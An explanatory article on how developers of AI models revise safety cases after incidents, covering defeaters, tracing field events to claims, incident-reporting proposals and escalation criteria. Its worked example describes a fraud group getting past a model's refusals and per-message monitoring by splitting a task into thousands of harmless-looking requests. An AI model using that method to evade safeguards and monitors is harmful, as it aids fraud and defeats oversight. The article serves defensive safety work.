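# Revising AI safety arguments after incidents and field evidence

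## Safety cases and what can count against them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The system might be a nuclear reactor, a military aircraft or, in recent years, a large AI model. Its developer writes the argument before a major decision, such as whether to release an AI model to the public. Reviewers look for faults in the argument, and a board or regulator relies on it to make the decision. The system then runs for months or years, during which people misuse it, complain about it, find ways around its safeguards and sometimes come to harm. Any of this may show that the argument was wrong from the start or has since become wrong.

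A safety case consists of a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two, according to *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that studies risks from advanced AI). A *claim* here is a statement that can be true or false and on which the conclusion depends. Safety case writers usually break a large claim into smaller ones that a test result or a record can support. The developer bears the burden of proof, since readers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

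A safety case also has a scope, the conditions under which it holds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. The case's objective is to keep the model's probability of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million per year. Its scope allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software. Once the model's gains exceed that allowance, the case expires and the developer must write a new one.

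### From Windscale to frontier AI

Safety cases grew out of accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. The change was part of a move away from detailed design rules, which tend to lag behind the engineering in industries that change quickly. Instead, a regulator would set the goal, and the operator, who knew the plant better, would argue that it had met the goal.

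Other industries followed, mostly after disasters of their own. An explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough in 1974 reshaped the control of major hazards on land, and the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform led to safety case regulations offshore. Barrell (1992), who ran the offshore division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive while it drafted those regulations, remarked that it often takes a major accident to make industry and legislators look at the gaps in existing controls. The railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing adopted them after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it acquires. Under the much-cited definition in its Standard 00-56, the argument must show that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application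 in a specific operating environment. The argument therefore does not cover a new application, even if the system itself is unchanged.

The standard warning about safety cases also comes from military aviation. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, in Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, called the loss an "accident waiting to happen" and described seven factors that had combined over three decades. Habli and colleagues cite his review to warn that a safety case can become a paper exercise that does little for safety. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation devotes an appendix of its guide for inspectors to the review's list of shortcomings. Whether even well-written safety cases work is less settled than their long use suggests. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible rather than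 because of conclusive evidence that they help.

AI researchers and developers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. The AI Security Institute made them a research agenda, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks (company-wide policies for managing severe risks). The institute's researchers acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case, because nobody knew how to make a robust argument that a frontier system is safe.

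Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that work on AI safety cases has left out part of established practice, in which a safety case runs from first design to decommissioning. The AI work concentrates on deployment, and treats a model as safe because the developer could find nothing wrong with it then. In aerospace, they point out, a system is safe to deploy because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests are one step among many. Their criticism is mainly about what happens before release, but it also matters afterwards. If a safety case consists of clean test results, developers have little to go back to when one of those results turns out to be misleading. With a record of design decisions, they would at least have some idea which decision to reconsider.

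Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss what happens after release, describing a safety case as a living document. For example, if the case estimates how often a refusal technique works, the developer should track how often it works in practice. Updates could come at regular intervals or in response to triggers, such as a new jailbreak (a technique that gets a model to ignore its safety training). In their conclusion, they leave when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment to further research, and suggest that software and self-driving cars may hold lessons.

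### An example argument

Suppose a developer wants to offer a general-purpose model to the public. The model is hosted, meaning it runs on the developer's own computers and users reach it through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor the traffic and cut it off. The danger at issue is that the model could help with serious cyberattacks, and the developer concludes that it is safe enough for this use. Five claims support that conclusion.

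| Claim | What it states | Evidence at release |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gives novices little help with serious cyberattacks | A trial in which novices with the model did hardly better at hacking exercises than novices with a search engine |
| Safeguard | Getting past the model's refusals takes many expert hours | Logs of the hours that hired testers spent before each success |
| Rate | The model gives fewer than a stated number of harmful answers per million | A hand-checked sample of answers from a limited early release |
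| Detection | The developer finds serious misuse within days | A drill in which staff posed as attackers and timed the monitoring team |
| Response | The developer can restrict access within hours | Timed rehearsals of suspending accounts and switching off features |

The claims describe a series of barriers. For the model to contribute to a serious attack, it would have to give real help to someone who could not carry out the attack alone. That person would have to get past the refusals, or happen to receive one of the rare harmful answers, and then finish the work before the developer noticed and closed the account.

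The barriers depend on one another, so they offer less reassurance than their number suggests. Being able to restrict access within hours helps little if nobody notices the misuse for months. The rate claim holds partly because few users know how to defeat the refusals, so an easy and popular bypass would undermine both that claim and the safeguard claim. The conclusion can be false even if all five claims are true. For example, a monitoring team that takes days to review suspicious activity would be too late to stop an attacker who needs the model for only one afternoon.

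### Defeaters

Arguments like this one are *defeasible*, which means that the premises support the conclusion but can be true while the conclusion is false, and that additional information can defeat the support (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Defeasible Reasoning*). A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim.

The vocabulary of defeaters comes from the philosopher John Pollock. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) considers a reason P for believing Q that falls short of proof. A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that P supports Q. For example, an object's red appearance is a reason to think it is red. If the observer then learns that red lights are shining on it, this undercuts the appearance as evidence, although it is no reason to think the object is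 some other colour. On this account, a justified belief can lose its justification when further reasoning produces an argument against it. A developer can therefore withdraw a safety claim after an incident without admitting that it was careless to accept the claim.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, brought defeaters into safety engineering and gave attacks on the evidence a name of their own, which makes three kinds. With the safeguard claim as the target, they look like this:

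- A *rebutting defeater* shows the claim false: a hobbyist gets past the refusals in an afternoon.
- An *undermining defeater* shows the evidence false: the testers' logs turn out to describe an older version of the model with stricter refusals.
- An *undercutting defeater* breaks the step from evidence to claim: the logs are accurate, but every tester worked in English and many users do not.

Pollock held that rebutting and undercutting defeaters cover every case. He has a point, because people also believe evidence for reasons, so an attack on the evidence can count as a rebuttal of a claim lower in the argument. The longer list is still more useful for revising a safety case, because each kind of defeater calls for a different response. The developer has to examine the model in the hobbyist's case, check its test records in the case of the outdated logs, and run new tests in the case of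 the English-only testing before anyone knows whether the model has a fault.

Goodenough and colleagues work through an example about the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the keypad's markings are unambiguous, and part of the evidence is logs that show no user errors. A few logged errors caused by misread markings would refute the claim, but error-free logs do much less to establish it, because someone may have recorded them inaccurately, the trials may have been too few to expose every confusing situation, and the users or the conditions may have been untypical. Goodenough and colleagues identify six doubts about the claim in all and eliminate four. They write this as 4|6, read as "four out of six", which is a tally and not a probability. The two remaining doubts, untypical users and untypical conditions, are about whether testing resembled actual use, so only knowledge of actual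 use can settle them.

An open doubt lowers confidence by one step in the tally, but Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, are much stricter. Until someone has investigated a doubt, or defeater, the claim it points to counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the conclusion. If the investigation confirms the doubt, the safety case's authors must change the case and possibly the system, unless they judge the flaw small enough to accept openly as a residual risk. If it refutes the doubt, the original argument stands and the record stays in the file for later reviewers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to AI.

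Read literally, the rule would invalidate the example model's safety case from the first unexamined report of a broken refusal. Bloomfield and colleagues expect active defeaters to appear during development or assessment and to disappear soon after, whereas a model in public use attracts new doubts every day. A developer that adopts the strict rule after release therefore needs a way to decide which reports count as defeaters. The rule does not provide one, and Bloomfield and colleagues leave people to judge whether a doubt bears on the claim it challenges.

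A developer can respond honestly to contrary evidence in several ways. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) lists fixing the system, restricting the claim (for instance, by ruling out use under certain conditions), showing that the contrary evidence is mistaken, and continuing with less confidence. He also allows the developer to leave the argument unchanged when the new evidence fits a doubt that the case had already left open. This last response is legitimate but easy to abuse, because a vague enough admission of doubt will cover almost any later failure.

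Good records make such abuse harder. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that authors record why they included or dismissed each defeater, and which assumptions about the data and operating conditions they relied on. When one of those assumptions fails, reviewers can see which dismissed defeaters to reconsider. The paper also warns against "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make an evaluation look more thorough than it was.

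### Kinds of event

*Field evidence* is anything people learn from a system's use or operation, rather than from planned tests before release. Much of it starts with an event, and the common words for such events are easy to confuse.

An *incident* is an event in which a system caused or contributed to harm, or crossed a boundary set for it. Legal definitions are narrower. One incident was the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg. It would also be an incident if the example model, while checking one company's network for weaknesses, broke into another company's network, even if it did no damage.

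A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by luck or because a late safeguard worked. The reason affects which claims the event supports. Suppose someone talks the example model into helping with an attack, and the monitoring team closes the account an hour before the attack is due. That is evidence against the safeguard claim and for the detection claim. If the attack fails only because the victim's servers happened to be down, the evidence against the safeguard claim is just as strong, but the event supports no other claim.

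A *complaint* is a statement by a user, or by someone else the system affected, that the system did something wrong. Nobody has checked it when it arrives, and the person may be mistaken about what happened or why. A *misuse report* is an account of how people used a system, or tried to use it, to cause harm. The developer typically writes it from its own monitoring, so it covers only the misuse that the developer detected and chose to describe.

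A *published attack* is a publicly disclosed method of defeating a safeguard, whether or not anyone has used it to do harm. It can prove that the safeguard fails under some conditions without showing how often it fails in practice. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues give the example of an incident response team that finds a jailbreak on social media. The team consults the safety case written at release, which may have allowed for that possibility, to decide whether the existing safeguards are sufficient.

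Some revisions to a safety argument happen on dates fixed in advance, whether or not anything has gone wrong, while others follow an event and start with the claims it casts doubt on.

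## Tracing a field event to the claims it weakens

Investigators of a failure usually ask what went wrong in the system, and less often which part of the safety case was wrong. In *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle*, Greenwell, Strunk and Knight (2004) argued that people do not always learn as much as they could from the usual analysis about flaws in the safety argument. They proposed a framework for finding those flaws and tried it on the failure history of an air-traffic-control safety system.

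Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give a more detailed method. Developers write most safety cases before the system runs, so the argument rests on predictions about equipment and operators, and experience will almost inevitably contradict some of them. Kelly and McDermid divide the work that follows into a damage phase, in which engineers find out what a challenge does to the argument, and a recovery phase, in which they repair it. Adapted to events in the field, the damage phase comes to six steps:

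1. Write down what people observed, without explaining it.
2. List every claim that would make the event surprising if the claim were true.
3. Decide whether the event rebuts each of those claims, undermines its evidence or undercuts the step between them.
4. Follow the damage upward to the conclusion.
5. Look for other models and deployments that rest on the same claims.
6. Record why the remaining claims are untouched.

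### A fraud group and the example model

Suppose a bank contacts the developer of the example model about a fraud against the bank's customers. The developer's investigators find that a group used the model for six weeks, through 40 accounts, to build fake login pages and programs that took over company email accounts. The group split the work into 12,000 small requests, none of which mentioned fraud or a victim. The model refused 200 of them and gave 600 answers that the investigators judged harmful when they read them in sequence. The monitoring software raised no alert. The developer closes the accounts three hours after the bank's message.

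The written observation should stop there. "The group jailbroke the model" is already an interpretation, and it draws attention to the refusals and away from the monitoring. Investigators should also note what they do not know, such as how long the group took to find its method.

They then go through the whole safety case, including claims nobody suspects. Kelly and McDermid warn that a serious challenge can look harmless, and give the example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety case assumes, perhaps implicitly, that drivers will act on the buzzer. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex, and the assumption becomes false even though no equipment has failed.

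For the fraud, the results look like this, provided the developer's rules count the takeover of email accounts as serious misuse.

| Claim | What the event does to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Rebuts it: the misuse lasted six weeks, and a bank found it | Fails |
| Safeguard | Undercuts it: the testers sought forbidden answers within one conversation, while the group spread its task over many | Loses support |
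| Rate | Undercuts it: the reviewers of the early sample judged each answer alone, and so could have passed answers like these | Loses support |
| Capability | Nothing so far: the group's members corrected the model's code, so they were not novices | Survives |
| Response | Nothing: the developer closed the accounts within hours | Survives |

The safeguard claim may still be true, since the group may have spent hundreds of expert hours on its method. But the testers' logs no longer support it well, because they measure a different kind of attack. The developer has the burden of proof, so it cannot keep the claim merely because nobody has refuted it. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes a similar way to sort the parts of a safety case, using an algorithm that traces design changes through the case and marks each part for revision, rechecking or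 reuse.

### Following the damage upward

In Kelly and McDermid's method, doubt about a claim or piece of evidence spreads to every claim it supports, and doubt about an assumption spreads to everything argued under that assumption. These rules are deliberately pessimistic, and an engineer then decides how much of the possible damage is real, which takes time. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of the published methods, found that they flag more parts of a safety case than a change really affects, and that companies still do this work by hand.

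Sometimes a claim is still supported after some of its evidence is undermined. In Kelly and McDermid's main example, a nuclear reactor's trip system, which shuts the reactor down, must respond in under five seconds. An analysis of the code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. The engineers then learn that the analysis tool was flawed. The tests still support the five-second claim, with plenty of margin, so the engineers could accept a weaker argument for a while. Kelly and McDermid think the best repair is probably to run the analysis again on a corrected tool.

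The example model's safety case has no such spare support. The response claim remains true but adds almost no support, because the misuse went undetected for six weeks. The capability claim covers only novices, so against skilled criminals the developer is left with refusals of unknown strength. The conclusion therefore loses its support, even though the event does not show that the model made a serious attack possible.

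Repairs need tracing too, since a change that fixes one part of an argument can damage another. For example, if the developer makes its monitoring more sensitive, the team will have more alerts to read and may take longer to handle each one.

### Other deployments and untouched claims

Suppose the developer uses the same monitoring software for an older model and a version for business customers. The detection claims in those two safety cases are now in doubt as well, although nobody has found any fraud there. Shared evidence is harder to spot. Kelly and McDermid concede that a diagram of the argument shows which evidence supports which claim, but not how one piece of evidence depends on another. If reviewers followed the same instructions when checking samples from all three models, all three rate claims have lost support. The developer will only notice this if it kept a separate record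 of how it produced the evidence.

Kelly and McDermid also recommend writing down the reason for each decision that an event does not affect a claim, because a mistake there can hide the rest of the damage. For the capability claim, the reason is that the group's members corrected the model's code. If the police later find that a beginner did most of the work, a reviewer can see at once that this decision no longer holds. The event tested only account suspension, not switching off features, and the note on the response claim should include this limit.

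### One counterexample against a rate

A single harmful answer refutes the claim that the model never gives one, but not the claim that it gives fewer than one per million. Suppose the example model gave three billion answers during the six weeks and its safety case allows one harmful answer per million, or 3,000 in all. The 600 answers to the fraud group are a fifth of that. Other harmful answers may have gone unnoticed, so 600 is a minimum, but it is not enough to show that the rate is above the limit.

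The claim can still be true and be the wrong one to rely on. The group's harmful answers come to 0.2 per million requests across all users but 5 per cent of the group's own requests, and the second figure is the one that matters to someone planning a fraud. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a similar gap between traditional safety engineering, which may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or fewer, and tests of AI models, in which jailbreaks succeed tens of per cent of the time. They add that nobody can say whether such a figure is acceptable without knowing how people will use the model.

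A developer can make a rate claim testable by fixing a threshold for it beforehand. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to link the claims in a safety case to measurements that have thresholds. According to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, a measurement beyond its threshold means that the claim is false, although a claim can also be false while the measurement stays within bounds. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) allows that a breach in the early months of commercial use may show only that the developer based the threshold on poor assumptions. This is reasonable when the original figure was largely a guess, but a developer that relaxes the threshold after every breach no longer has a claim that events can refute.

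### Safeguards with a shared weakness

Developers often rely on several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If each of three safeguards misses one attack in a hundred, and they fail independently, all three will miss about one attack in a million. But if one attack in a thousand exploits a weakness that all three share, at least one in a thousand will get through, a thousand times as many. Separate tests of each safeguard could still show only one miss in a hundred.

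In engineering, a *common-cause failure* occurs when one underlying problem, such as a flood, disables several parts at about the same time. In a *common-mode failure*, several parts fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software. McDermid and colleagues apply both ideas to AI. Two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and a safeguard adapted from the model it guards may share that model's blind spots. They therefore doubt safety cases that rely on one AI system to show that another is safe, unless the two are different models trained on different data.

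A safety case should state explicitly that its safeguards fail independently, if it relies on that. In an example from *Safety Case Development*, a design with two parallel lanes is sufficient "so long as the lanes fail independently", and an analysis of common-mode failures has to support that condition. The example model's safety case contains no such claim, although its argument from successive barriers depends on one. The fraud group got past both the refusals and the monitoring, but this alone does not prove a shared weakness, because independent safeguards will occasionally fail together by chance. The group's method is better evidence. If the refusals and the monitoring both judged one message at a time, a task split into harmless-looking pieces would get past both, and so would later tasks split the same way.

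### Events that match no claim

Suppose the group had instead used the model to hold long, affectionate conversations with lonely people and talk them out of their savings. The example argument is about cyberattacks, so none of its five claims would make this event surprising. The developer might decide that such fraud is outside the scope of the safety case. But if the case is meant to show that the model is safe for public use, the event reveals a hazard that its authors missed.

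Omissions like this can be fatal. According to a summary of the Nimrod inquiry by the safety consultancy Risktec (2018), the aircraft's safety case took four years to produce and missed the key dangers. The inquiry concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot pipe. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had each played a part, and earlier incidents should have served as a warning. When a safety case omits a hazard, an incident that reveals the hazard contradicts none of the case's claims, so people who look only for contradicted claims may dismiss the incident as irrelevant.

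Ratiu and colleagues propose a check for self-driving cars that would catch some of these omissions. It looks for losses that occur while every measurement attached to the lower-level claims is within bounds. The developer should then add new measurements, because the existing ones gave no warning. A safety case can also explicitly claim that its list of hazards is complete. An event that matches no other claim then rebuts this one, and the developer has to deal with it.

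### Ortega's definition of an incident

Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, would write this kind of tracing into law. The proposal covers only extreme threats to national security, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of control over autonomous AI systems. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", which is a safety case about those threats. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in it. The argument for this definition has four premises:

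- Future AI systems could cause thousands of deaths within months, as could nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms.
- Because the dangers are alike, the incident rules in those fields are good models for AI.
- Those rules have clear criteria and cover events that did no harm. In 2024, for example, a US nuclear operator reported that a secondary containment system had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down.
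- The best-known definition for AI lacks a clear test. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" grave harm. Staff with no expert on water systems at hand might struggle to apply those words to an attack on a treatment plant, whereas a safety case would settle much of the question in advance.

The step from similar dangers to similar rules is the weakest. Nuclear rules are easy to apply because they list things that operators can observe, such as the activation of an emergency cooling system. Deciding whether an event weakens a claim takes judgement, and Ortega concedes that this may sometimes be hard. Ortega also does not say how strong the evidence must be, and at one point uses broader wording that includes events that weaken the *evidence* for a claim. If the developer of the example model had caught the fraud group within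 two days, the event would have refuted none of the five claims, and only the broader wording would clearly have made it reportable.

The proposed regime has three phases. In the preparatory phase, the developer writes the safety case, which determines what will count as an incident. In the rapid response phase, the developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates an emergency response if necessary. In the last phase, which Ortega calls "hardening defenses", the agency can demand logs and access to the model to find the cause. It can then order all relevant developers to change their safeguards.

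Ortega illustrates this with a criminal who uses a model to help write deceptive emails to the staff of an electricity grid. The developer had claimed that its safeguards would resist jailbreaks, so the event counts as an incident even though the developer had not foreseen such attacks in its case. The agency traces the failure to a new jailbreak and orders developers to test their models against similar ones. It also requires every developer that had overlooked such emails to add them to its case. In effect, the agency searches across companies for other deployments that rest on the same claim, which no single developer could do.

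Feakins and colleagues write that a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers, who have historically treated safety cases and security cases as separate. That is a fair warning about borrowing methods from one field for the other, but it does not count against the definition, because an event can weaken a claim in either kind of document.

A more damaging objection is that the definition gives developers a reason to be vague. If the example developer had claimed only that the model's cyber risk was acceptable, the six-week fraud would have had no detection claim to refute. Ortega acknowledges this incentive and suggests that the agency review each case before release. The agency could require, at a minimum, high-level claims such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". If a novice then used the model to create and spread malware, this would weaken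 that claim even if the case had never mentioned malware. It would also weaken the claim that the developer's list of risks was comprehensive.

The claim of comprehensiveness is the more useful part of this reply, because a new type of attack directly contradicts it. The high-level claim is less useful because "unacceptable" doesn't specify a level of risk. A developer could call almost any fraud acceptable, while a strict agency could say that every misuse weakens the claim a little and would soon have more reports than it could read. The agency would do better to reject any safety case that lacks specific claims, such as a claim about how quickly the developer finds misuse. Its reviewers would also have to judge the figures in those claims. If the example developer had promised to find serious misuse within three months, the six-week fraud would not have contradicted its detection claim.

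## Deciding which events reopen the argument

A developer that reassessed its safety case after every complaint would have little time for other work, so it needs *triggers*, which are conditions that oblige it to reassess. When an event meets one of these conditions, the developer *reopens the argument*, which means it re-examines the claims that the event casts doubt on and may withdraw the conclusion. The developer should set triggers in advance because, after an incident, the people who judge its severity usually have an interest in keeping the product on the market.

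### Six criteria

The most familiar criterion is the *severity* of the harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found graduated severity thresholds in every field they used for comparison. A threshold in deaths or money is easy to apply and catches the events that no one could justify ignoring, but it excludes near misses. If the fraud group had used the example model for six weeks and stolen nothing, the evidence against the detection claim would be just as strong. A severe event can also prompt a reassessment that the argument doesn't need, because a safety case that allows a few harmful answers per million already accounts for the possibility that one of them does serious damage.

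*Novelty* matters because a new kind of failure may expose a hazard that the safety case omits. But a familiar failure can be worse. If a jailbreak works again after the developer thought it had fixed the weakness, the fix has failed. Gomez and colleagues considered novelty as a criterion but dropped it, reasoning that it is not sufficient alone and that their criteria for patterns and near misses cover what matters about it. Reviewers can judge novelty more easily against a safety case than in general, because they can check whether the event matches any claim in it.

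*Centrality* is how much of the conclusion rests on the weakened claim. Engineers can test it by deleting the claim and checking whether the remaining claims still support the conclusion. In the example argument, the response claim gives little support without the detection claim, so even a harmless event that refutes the detection claim should reopen the argument. The criterion depends on a good written argument, because it misses hazards left out of the argument. It can also miss gradual damage, when several minor claims each lose some support.

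Reopening the argument because of *repetition* catches harms that look minor one at a time. Thousands of users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, separately made sexualised images of people without their consent, peaking at about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one such image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, and the whole pattern four or five. But waiting for repetition means ignoring the first event, however informative it is. Someone also has to recognise that two events share a cause, and set statistical limits that separate a real increase from chance or user growth.

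An event has wide *reach* if other deployments rely on the claim it weakens. A small fault in software that monitors ten products may deserve more attention than a larger fault in software that monitors only one. Reach is of little use for judging events in a system with a single deployment, such as a model that a developer uses only internally, because a failure there could still be grave.

The last criterion is *reversibility*. Gomez and colleagues divide it into four parts: whether people can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical system and restore society to its earlier state. A developer can suspend an account but cannot recall a model's parameters once a thief has copied them. The criterion gives a reason to act early on harms that are hard to reverse. However, it gives too little weight to harms that are easy to undo but happen constantly, and in the first hours after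 an incident nobody may know whether the harm is reversible.

### The cost rule

Novelty and repetition mostly affect how likely it is that a claim is false, or that one is missing. The other four criteria mostly affect how much a false claim would cost. A simple rule combines the two. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is false, *L* the loss that a reassessment would avoid if it is false, and *C* the cost of the reassessment. A developer that does nothing accepts an expected loss of *p* × *L*. A developer that reassesses pays *C* whether or not the claim turns out to be false. It should therefore reassess when

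*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

If a review costs $200,000 and the avoidable loss from a false safety claim is $50 million, the review is worthwhile when the chance that the claim is false exceeds 200,000 / 50,000,000, or 0.4 per cent. A developer that is 99 per cent sure the claim is true should still reassess it rather than wait for proof that it is false, because a 1 per cent chance of error is above that threshold.

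The inputs are hard to estimate. Suppose the developer put the chance that its safeguard claim was false at 2 per cent before the fraud, and considers such a fraud five times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds that the claim is false then rise from 2:98 to 10:98, a probability of about 9 per cent. But both the 2 per cent and the factor of five are guesses, since there is no long record of AI safety claims that later proved true or false. The loss is even less certain, because most of it comes from rare disasters. The threshold becomes 4 per cent if the avoidable loss is $5 million, and 0.04 per cent if it is $500 million.

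*L* includes only the loss that a review would avoid. In this example the probability was already 2 per cent before anything happened, five times the threshold, but the developer did not need to review its safety case continually, because repeating the same tests on the same model would probably find nothing and so avoid almost no loss. An event makes a review more valuable by showing the reviewers where to look. They may still miss the flaw, and if they would find it only half the time, the avoidable loss halves and the threshold doubles to 0.8 per cent.

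The threshold for reassessing also depends on whose losses are counted. If the developer would bear only $2 million of the $50 million loss and the public the rest, a developer that counts only its own losses will not reassess until the probability reaches 10 per cent. This is a good reason to agree the figures with someone outside the company.

Despite these problems the rule is useful, because people who cannot say whether a probability is 2 or 9 per cent may still agree that it is above 0.4 per cent. The rule also favours doing cheap checks before expensive ones. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $100 and could avoid the same loss, a one in 500,000 chance of doing so would justify it. Few quick checks could avoid such a loss on their own, but they can pick out the events that deserve a full review.

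### The nuclear precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has long scored events this way. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme scores an event by how close it came to damaging a reactor's core, whether or not it caused harm.

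The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Analysts start with a computer model of the plant, which contains the sequences of failures that could damage the core, along with the probability of each failure. They mark the equipment that failed in the event as failed in the model and leave the remaining equipment at its usual probability of failure. They then allow for repairs the crew could have made and recalculate the probability of core damage.

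In an example calculation with invented figures, a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two emergency diesel generators is broken. Core damage would now require three more failures: the second generator (a 5 per cent chance), a steam-driven cooling pump (5 per cent) and the crew's attempt to restore power in time (20 per cent). If these failures are independent, the *conditional core damage probability* is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 5 in 10,000.

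If the generator had been broken for three months but no storm came, analysts would calculate the *increase* in the probability of core damage over those months. If the plant loses outside power once every 25 years on average, the chance of losing it in three months is about 1 per cent, so the increase is about 5 in a million.

An event is a *precursor* if the relevant probability is at least one in a million, an *important precursor* at one in 10,000 and a *significant precursor* at one in 1,000. The invented storm would therefore be an important precursor, and the three months with a broken generator an ordinary one. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. Among these, the relevant probability was 40 per cent for the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry and 6 in 1,000 for the degraded reactor vessel head discovered at Davis-Besse in 2002, combined with other faults there.

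For events that shut down a reactor or otherwise disturb it, the threshold is either one in a million or the plant's own probability of core damage after a permanent loss of its main feedwater or of the condenser that removes its heat, whichever is larger. This excludes routine shutdowns, but it can also exclude events that look dramatic. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant cut off part of its outside power. Analysts put the probability of core damage at 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor.

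Most events never reach a detailed calculation. Operators filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). A first screening removed 141 that met none of the written criteria, such as the failure of a safety system. Of the remaining 24, nine proved to be precursors, and the NRC identified a tenth from an inspection. Over the decade to 2024 it found 74 precursors, two of which accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. The number of precursors would therefore be a poor guide to how close the industry had come to an accident.

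The scores depend on the plant models, most of which still leave out fires and floods inside the plant. Analysts must assess those hazards separately, and they have included earthquakes in analyses of degraded equipment only since 2018. An event that involves a missing hazard could score too low. The NRC partly guards against this by also using the programme to check the accident scenarios that its models predict. The programme does not itself force an operator to change anything. The NRC sends each finished analysis to the operator to consider and handles the operator's failures through a separate inspection process.

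An AI developer could not simply copy the NRC's calculation. The NRC has decades of records on pumps and generators, and attackers, unlike broken equipment, look for ways around the remaining safeguards. But the developer can still list what else would have had to fail for the incident to be more serious. In the six-week fraud, the group had already got past the refusals and the monitoring. Little except its own aims and abilities prevented a more serious attack, which is a strong reason to reopen the argument.

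### An escalation framework tested on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know which AI incidents should prompt an international response, which is a different decision from reopening a safety case. Their framework has eight criteria, applied in order:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. No exclusion applies, such as an existing legal exception for military uses.
3. The incident calls for immediate escalation, whether or not it did harm: a model helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone stole a model's parameters, or the developer lost control.
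4. The incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case assessors judge them together.
5. The harm belongs to a recognised category and is severe or catastrophic, the top two of five levels.
6. Containing the incident requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. A near miss revealed a kind of failure that threatens other systems or countries.

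There are three possible outcomes. *Escalate* calls for international coordination, *alert* for sharing information or offering support, and *discard* for no international response.

Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten documented incidents, varying the details to see when the outcome would change. It classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The framework worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored group's use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage. It also flagged a near miss in which security researchers reached an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. Actual harm was low, but the incident was classified as an alert because of criterion 8.

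Slow psychological harm was much harder to assess. OpenAI had disclosed that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues escalated this case and the Grok images by grouping many small harms under criterion 4. But they also report that neither case reached the "severe" level in any single category of harm, and that the framework has no way to add up moderate scores across categories. Both escalations therefore seem to rest more on the assessors' judgement than on the written rules, and an assessor who followed those rules literally might well have missed both cases.

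Such harms also have no beginning or end, so a trigger designed for single events will fire either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring them against a tolerance and acting when their rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. This works only if the starting level is acceptable. The developer should state in the safety case what level is acceptable and why, or it may treat whatever level of harm it first measured as normal.

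They found similar gaps in current law, which mostly requires confirmed harm and assesses incidents one at a time. But the evidence for their own framework is limited. They scored the incidents themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently. All ten incidents were also notable enough to attract attention, so the test shows little about how many false alarms the framework would produce among everyday reports.

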